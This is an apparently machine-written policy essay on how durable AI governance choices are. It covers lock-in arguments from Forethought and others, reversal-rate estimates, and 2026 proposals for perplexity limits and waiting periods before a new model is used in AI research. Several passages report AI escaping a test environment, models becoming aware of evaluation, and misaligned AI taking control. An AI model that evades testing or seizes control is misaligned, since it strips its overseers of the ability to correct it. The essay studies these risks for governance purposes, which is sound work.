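The Trump administration has objected to the framework's content without trying to withdraw it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those cuts would matter more than most edits to a voluntary guide because Texas and Montana refer to the latest version, so NIST could change what counts as good practice in both states without a vote in either legislature. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which staff updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a plan to extend it to critical infrastructure. Its permanence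 is *untested*, since nobody has much reason to abolish an optional guide.

### What keeps a purpose intact

The British and American institutes started in the same week, under the same name, with equally weak legal protection, so the law can't explain why the British one kept more of its purpose. Part of the reason is money, which let the British institute recruit more than 100 technical staff and keep enough of them to form its own view of a new model. The American center has depended heavily on partners and on leaders who changed often. Both also needed a government willing to hear bad news. Burnham published the British institute's warning the day after it was written, while the White House has withheld even the method of its own tests.

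The comparison is somewhat unfair to the American institute, because Britain's has never faced a hostile government. Labour did not object to the British institute's work when it took over from the Conservatives in 2024, whereas Trump had promised to repeal the AI policy of the opponent from whom he inherited the American one. A new party could win the next British general election, due by August 2029, and redirect the institute as quickly as Kyle did.

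A statute would help if it listed the American center's tasks, required it to publish its results and gave its director a fixed term, because a commerce secretary would then need Congress's consent to end any of these. Both institutes survived without a statute, so a law that only established the center would protect what was least at risk. A law that listed its tasks would also make it harder for officials to drop those that had become useless. It would need funding as well, because a center with $10 million a year can comply with a duty to publish by testing very little.

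## Whether the record applies to more capable AI

Choices in this record were reversed for ordinary reasons. A rival offered something better, as when Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama. A newly elected government had different aims, which ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed. The people behind a promise resigned, or interest faded, as with MMLU. Some philosophers and AI researchers think much more capable AI could remove all of these causes. If they are right, choices made in the coming decades could last far longer than those made between 2015 and 2024.

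### Storing, copying and enforcing a goal

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, a higher bar than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. They consider a feature of the future locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has dropped sharply, whereas David and Arthur used "lock-in" to mean a trap that no user can escape by acting alone. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they say much less about whether anyone would.

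They first argue that writing preserves too little for anyone to work out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology. An AI that had learned its founders' views in detail could answer such questions long after the founders died. It could also settle disputes over wording, like the one between OpenAI and The Midas Project.

An AI model is easy to preserve by keeping several copies. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If an institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, an error requires at least two copies to be wrong, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. This assumes that copies fail independently, so they have to be in different places, where one data center fire can't destroy them all. Llama 2 already survives this way, on private disks that Meta can't reach. But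 even a perfect copy has no influence unless somebody runs it and gives it something to control.

Enforcement is therefore the step that matters most. In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, AI systems do all the essential work, including policing and defense. When a new dilemma comes up, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI, briefs each one differently and compares their answers. It resets its other systems often and has some of them supervise the rest. If an argument keeps changing the AIs' minds, the institution can shield them from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

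They are confident that the storage step would work and that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could defend itself. They are less sure about enforcement, because they can't rule out every way in which an AI's goals might drift. Enforcement also requires solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They expect this to be easier for a dominant institution, which could use slow, inefficient methods and ban its competitors.

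Nobody can reliably align AI today, as the British institute's warning to Burnham made clear. Finnveden and colleagues argue, however, that if people build AGI without solving alignment, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, and that could be just as permanent.

### A third of the uncertainty

The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which answers the objection that, short of human extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out". To avoid washing out, an effect must depend on events that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is.

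MacAskill calls this persistent path dependence and is wary of the term "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave. Some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course but never do. Under the definitions used for the AI choices, such a regime would be entrenched but reversible. Whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world might also shape the distant future, even if the winner's system of government changed many times. He sees lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

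MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, will fall by about a third this century. Someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 could therefore explain about a third of the variation in how the very long run turns out. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Events such as a worldwide concentration of power or the settlement of space would therefore account for more than a sixth of the total variance. The one-third figure is his personal judgment, and he does not derive it.

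MacAskill also argues that rulers who are secure only briefly can make their power permanent. A world government that expects to last 10 years can use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. With a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years, but it will fall eventually. If the chance of falling starts at 10 percent and halves each period, it has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Anthropic's founders did something faintly similar when they used their control before the flotation to secure a majority of most later votes, but they arranged for that control to end.

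A history full of change doesn't rule out future stability. MacAskill illustrates this with a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The analogy gives no reason to expect stability, though, so the case for expecting it depends on whether AI would remove the things that made earlier choices reversible.

### Rivals

MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Mozilla estimates, for example, that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones and that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If AI cut the doubling time to one month and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, closed models could handle tasks 21 times as long.

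So far, other laboratories have kept up with the leader, and the best open models have stayed within a few months of the best closed ones despite American chip controls. These laboratories learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers, and a leader that stopped publishing its methods and selling access to its models would cut them off from both. The record covers only the first months in which AI has greatly sped up AI research, so it is weak evidence about whether a laboratory could get far ahead.

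The distribution of power could also become fixed without any one group winning, though nothing in the record resembles this. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever held an area at the start could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case the rule for dividing them up would matter more than almost any later decision.

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to an earlier book of MacAskill's in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), finds a world of competing immortals easy to imagine. He worries more about MacAskill's remedy, which is to build institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people reflect. Hanson thinks such institutions could freeze values faster than competition would. The FRONTIER Act raises a mild form of the same problem because a single national standard would stop California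 from trying a stricter one, though Congress could repeal the act.

### Governments

Security forces made up of loyal AI systems would never join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. However, Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime able to prevent revolutions could still let people vote. If its founders made it stable against everything except elections, a new government could reverse a policy much as Trump reversed Biden's order.

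AI might even give elections more power over policy. Leftover staff, contracts and rules helped the US institute survive and delayed the full reversal of the worldwide chip rule. AI systems working as officials would remove that delay if they rewrote every rule and contract on a new minister's first day. This would also remove a safeguard, because the delay gives opponents time to organize and courts time to intervene.

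### People who stay and change their minds

Software doesn't age, so turnover looks like the cause of change that AI would most obviously remove. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who copied himself into every seat on the Politburo. Not all historians of dictatorship would expect ending aging alone to change much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but they also cite an analysis which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years without aging.

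When companies in this record abandoned their promises, they mostly did so without changing leaders. Altman ran OpenAI both when it capped investors' profits and when it removed the cap. Amodei ran Anthropic both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise. Demis Hassabis, who had sought independence for DeepMind, co-wrote the post introducing the version of Google's principles that dropped the list of banned uses. Government reversals more often followed a change of leader. Keeping the same executives indefinitely would therefore have done little to preserve the companies' promises. Hanson argues more generally that firms, cities and nations can last for centuries and still change their values.

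MacAskill replies that people may learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could make their own faith immune to evidence, and parents or AI developers could design successors who share their values. The record can't show whether people would use such tools, but it suggests that they dislike binding themselves. Anthropic wrote a way out for emergencies into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The OpenAI Foundation's board can give up the stock that secures its control. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution with a goal they could never change. People are more willing to bind their opponents, as Pierson observed of those who write constitutions.

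They might also accept a binding deal if it bound everyone. In the pause game, promises failed because neither company could check on the other. MacAskill suggests that two countries could have their military and police AI enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm that they would do so. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) makes a case for making some deals early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because later ones would reflect bargaining power. It also proposes safeguards, such as a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can stake and a way to void clearly misconceived deals. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer rival was a one-sided version of such a deal, with no means of enforcement.

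### Loss of interest

AI could speed up obsolescence long before ending it, because faster progress would make benchmarks outdated sooner and change the effect of compute thresholds more quickly. MacAskill expects such change to stop only at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have discovered every major technology.

A stored interpreter could update an old rule to serve its purpose, but only if someone had already settled what that purpose was. Lawmakers never settled the purpose of the threshold of 10^26 operations, so even an AI that enforced their intentions perfectly could not determine whether to raise or lower it.

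### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how regulators could make trials quicker, and they see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

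Two of them had made the argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

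If Kapoor and colleagues are right, nobody will hand a government over to AI overnight, and critics will have years to object. They disagree with Finnveden and colleagues mainly about work whose success is hard to verify, such as running an institution. They see a growing gap between how AI does on such work and on easily verified tasks. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the gap closes, the enforcement step in *AGI and Lock-in* becomes much more plausible.

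The record supports the view that institutions are slow, but they are also slow to correct mistakes. During the Commerce Department's three-year delay over rented chips, data center owners in Southeast Asia acquired a reason to oppose any correction, which is another example of Collingridge's dilemma. The record consists mostly of laws, charters and promises, so it can't show how quickly hospitals, courts or ministries would hand their decisions to AI.

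### Options that close without a decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone building a permanent institution. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If each company replaces its workers with AI because its competitors do, every government could end up in a similar position. The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For instance, a state that paid everyone an income from AI profits would protect people from poverty, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

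Opinions might narrow in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result. The study found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. That fits the hypothesis but falls well short of showing that a population will converge on false beliefs, as the hypothesis predicts.

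In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People organize against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did in 1811 and American screenwriters did in 2023, when they fought for limits on AI. Europe's job protections and China's party controls would also probably lead to different outcomes. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He still accepts that early choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights, will have lasting effects.

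Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise to pause over several revisions before dropping the promise, and no single revision looked decisive. But a campaign and two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. In each case, identifiable people made the decision and could have made a different one. The record shows that commitments often weaken quietly, but it has no example of a society losing the ability to restore one.

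The record's best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues supports their premise that people have influence because others need their work. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, and Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its staff protested. If AI could do most of those employees' work, a company could ignore them, so its charter would matter more.

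## Estimating how reversible a new choice is

The record is too small to predict the fate of any single new choice, but it can support a rough estimate. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Describe reversal concretely enough that supporters and opponents could agree on whether it had happened, both in the text and in practice.
2. List everyone whose consent a change would need, and who appoints or pays them.
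3. List what would make a change costly: the switching costs of people who rely on the choice, any copies that nobody can recall, and the groups that would gain or lose.
4. Find past choices that depended on similar people and costs, and count the reversals.
5. Estimate the chance of reversal, then decide how much caution it warrants, given what a mistake would cost.

Most choices need to be split into parts before estimating how reversible they are. Nobody can recall Llama 2's weights, but Meta can change its release policy alone and developers can switch to Qwen, so a single estimate for "open release" would be wrong about at least one of the three. The definition of reversal chosen in the first step also affects the count in the fourth. Defining reversal as the withdrawal of a document would count Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as still in place, even though the company has dropped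 most of its duty to stop.

The list of veto holders goes out of date. Anthropic's flotation created new voting shares for its founders and employees, so a list from October 2026 was wrong by December. The list should also include people who have no vote but can make a change too damaging to carry out, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

### How long official choices last

Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) tracks the executive orders that US presidents issued between 1937 and 2013. An order was more likely to be revoked when the president in office was ideologically far from the one who had signed it. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order fits this pattern.

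Statutes usually change through amendment. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) measured how long major US laws went before Congress amended them. This depended partly on the politics of the year a law passed, and laws passed under divided government were at greater risk of amendment. An amendment is less drastic than a repeal, and it can strengthen a law or gut it. The European Union delayed its high-risk AI rules by amendment, and those duties are still in the text.

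*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced the spending of every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress regularly cuts and ends programs, contrary to the common belief that they last forever. A program was most vulnerable when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created it.

Two older studies of government agencies report very different survival rates. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, a loss of about a third of one percent a year. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) looked at agencies created after 1946 and found that 62 percent no longer existed by 1997. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed every agency created and closed in between. He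 also started with organizations that had already survived their early years. A new AI institute is more like the agencies in Lewis's study, so his 62 percent is the better starting point for estimating how likely it is to close. But both studies count only whether a body exists, so the American AI institute would count as a survivor in either of them despite its change of purpose.

The most consistent finding is that a choice is at risk when power passes to people who disagree with those who made it. For an American executive measure, the next date to watch is January 2029, when a new president takes office. Companies have no such schedule, and their leaders mostly abandoned promises they had made themselves. Studies of government are therefore little help in judging voluntary commitments, and the only evidence is the record in AI itself.

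### Counting a handful of cases

Suppose that *k* past choices resemble the new one and that *r* of them were reversed. The obvious estimate of the chance of reversal, *r*/*k*, gives absurd answers in small samples, since three reversals out of three would imply certainty. A standard correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

chance of reversal = (*r* + 1) / (*k* + 2)

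This adds one imaginary reversal and one imaginary survival to the count. Three out of three then gives 80 percent, and no cases at all gives 50 percent, a reasonable way to express ignorance.

For example, of seven voluntary promises by AI companies, five came under pressure. Google dropped its list of banned uses, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military work and its pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and Anthropic's promise to pause are in documents that each company has *kept in form only*. The other two, the White House and Seoul commitments, are *untested*.

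| What counts as a failure | Cases included | Failures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | 5 tested | 3 | 4/7, or 57% |
| Any loss of substance | 5 tested | 5 | 6/7, or 86% |
| Full reversal | All 7, untested as survivors | 3 | 4/9, or 44% |
| Any loss of substance | All 7, untested as survivors | 5 | 6/9, or 67% |

The estimate nearly doubles depending on the definitions. Any loss of substance should count as failure when the question is whether a new promise will protect people, because a document without its main duty protects nobody. Untested promises don't belong in the 86 percent, because nobody wanted to break them, but they help estimate whether pressure will come at all. Five of the seven promises came under pressure, which gives 6/9, or 67 percent, by the same formula. The chance that a promise will both come under pressure and fail is therefore 67 percent of 86 percent,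 or about 57 percent.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single pool that also contains the new choice, but they are not independent. Three of the five tested promises were OpenAI's, and competition contributed heavily to most of the failures, so the five cases carry less information than five independent ones would. The sample also leaves out dull promises that companies kept and promises that lapsed quietly.

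The formula also ignores time. Google's list lasted six years and eight months, OpenAI's computing pledge ten months, and Anthropic's promise to pause about two years and five months. Eight years after making its stand-aside promise, OpenAI published principles that omitted it. That is four failures over a combined 18 years or so, a rate of 22 percent a year, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of failure within two years. An estimate of the chance of reversal should therefore state the period it covers.

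### What waiting is worth

How cautious to be about a choice with a given chance of reversal depends on what people would learn by waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterward. If better information will arrive later, developing now removes the chance to use it. They showed that even someone who is indifferent to risk should count that loss against developing. The value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

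Take a company that is deciding whether to release a model. There is a 90 percent chance that the release gains 10 and a 10 percent chance that it loses 60. The units don't matter. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

Suppose instead that the company waits until testing has shown which case it is in, and releases only if the model is safe. Delay makes any gain worth 10 percent less, so waiting is worth

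0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1

Waiting wins easily because it avoids the loss of 60. Now suppose the company can withdraw the model after things go wrong, so that the damage stops at 3 and the withdrawal costs another 4. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 8.3

This narrowly beats waiting. The probabilities are the same as before, and reversibility alone has changed the answer.

The withdrawal has to be reliable, though. If it works with probability *q* and the full loss of 60 follows when it fails, releasing now is worth 3 + 5.3*q*, which exceeds 8.1 only if *q* is above 96 percent. A company that hosts its model might reach that figure for some harms, but one that publishes the weights would fall far short.

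Waiting also makes sense only if the company would learn something during the delay. Otherwise, waiting is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, and the company should release now. Competitors can reduce the value of waiting too, as the students who replicated GPT-2 did during OpenAI's staged release.

A safety rule that is easy to reverse gives weak protection, but it is also easy to try and to fix if it turns out to be badly designed. An estimate should therefore cover both the chance that opponents will remove the rule and the chance that supporters will be able to correct it. Two proposals from November 2026 differ on both.

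### A limit measured by perplexity

The first is a shared limit on how capable AI models may become. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies measure capability by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

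Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as the loss, or log-perplexity, enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He suggested that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea, with "evolving" limits that can loosen as safety methods improve.

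The limits are supposed to move, so a company would reverse the choice only by crossing or raising a limit before reaching the milestone. At present nobody could detect that. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

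Each company could also withdraw alone. In *our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why it changes its operating principles, which gives outsiders notice of a change but no say in it. The limit would affect the companies closest to it, and OpenAI may be one of the first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published curve shows a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further one to an unreleased model.

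The same curve shows a weakness in the measure. OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, write code and follow instructions. A limit set in 2023 a little beyond GPT-4's score would have restrained OpenAI very little until about the end of 2025. Some of the flatness may be an artifact, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and the test used only a small amount of text.

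In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models, predicting each one's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would also move researchers and computers into post-training.

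Companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. One company divides the passage into 200 tokens and reports a loss of 0.70 per token, while the other divides it into 250 and reports 0.56. Only the second appears to have gone far past the limit. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and Ivanov made one for his own comparison, but someone has to set the method before a limit is meaningful.

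Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool because it forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game and push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the main method of post-training. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity, but could be as capable as you like. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

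All five tested promises lost their substance, which gives the 86 percent above. A limit on the next generation of models would also come under pressure almost at once. But there are two reasons for a lower figure. First, a common limit is a matching promise, the kind that can hold in the pause game if companies can check on one another, and an outside evaluator with access could help by computing a loss score on fresh text. Second, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost." A roughly two-in-three chance of failure within a couple of years seems fair for a limit that includes outside checks, and a higher chance for one without them.

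A failed limit on AI models would leave the industry in a different position from where it started. The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that companies would keep developing better training methods while the limit was in force. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for such improvements, a company that dropped a limit after two years could train eight times as efficiently. Its next model might then be a bigger jump than any it would have made without the limit.

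A perplexity limit would be easy to drop, but perplexity might be hard to drop as the measure. Lawmakers kept copying the 10^26 compute threshold, so it outlasted the order that introduced it, and perplexity could spread the same way if the first bill on pacing adopted it. The FRONTIER Act allows its compute threshold only to rise, and a perplexity limit with a similar clause would be hard to tighten once companies had learned to get around it. Companies lose little by trying a voluntary limit now if they publish the method with the score. Legislators have more reason to wait until the arguments about tokens, post-training and gaming are settled, and then let a regulator raise or lower the limit.

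### A wait before the next model

The second proposal would slow the use of AI to build better AI. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, Amodei added that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it in its own AI research. He wants the law to require this wait, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

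Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. The company calls this an "experiment" in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could grow. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

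An open breach of the 14-day rule is easy to define, since someone would have used the new model for capabilities research too soon. Quiet erosion is more likely, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and which research aims at better capabilities. A company could train a model in stages and use an early stage, or describe a project as safety work when it also makes models stronger. Mahoney and Thelen argue that this kind of discretion lets people change what a rule does without changing its text.

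Outsiders could check a wait more easily than Anthropic's old promise to pause. Evaluators inside the company could check who used a new model during its first two weeks and for what. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that embedded evaluators from several organizations monitor, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Those figures wouldn't prove compliance, but a sudden rise in AI-led research just after a new model finished training would be a reason to ask questions.

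Anthropic has little reason to break the short wait, because it loses little by keeping it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this small because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Even if the delay kept growing at the 60-day rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The required wait is probably longer, because the 14-day wait added more delay per day than the 60-day wait. These numbers come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so they are better evidence of the rough scale of the delay than of the exact number of days.

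Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Investors don't seem to have expected much sacrifice either, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

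The option value of waiting also depends on whether anyone can learn enough during the wait. Fourteen days is probably too short. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report took about two to three months to appear. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about long enough for an outside review of that kind if the evaluators start on the first day. A legally required wait should depend on finished tests as well as elapsed time, because a company could otherwise let the 90 days pass and learn nothing.

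A law would be harder to undo than Anthropic's experiment, since Congress and the president would have to agree. Only a few cases are comparable. Of four AI laws that faced serious pressure, California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for top-tier models stand, lawmakers postponed the EU's high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its act. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance of failure is 2/6, or 33 percent, if only the replacement counts as a failure, and 50 percent if the postponement counts too. A mandatory wait would resemble the two laws that stand in covering only a handful of companies, but it would resemble the other two in demanding something that most of those companies don't already do. Fifty percent is therefore the better starting point, and the most likely failure is an amendment that shortens the wait or adds exemptions.

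Amodei's version would be harder to reverse because it would leave room for stricter state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If California had its own waiting period, a later Congress could end the practice only by repealing the federal rule and overriding the state one. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so the next draft will show whether the company has moved as far as its chief executive has.
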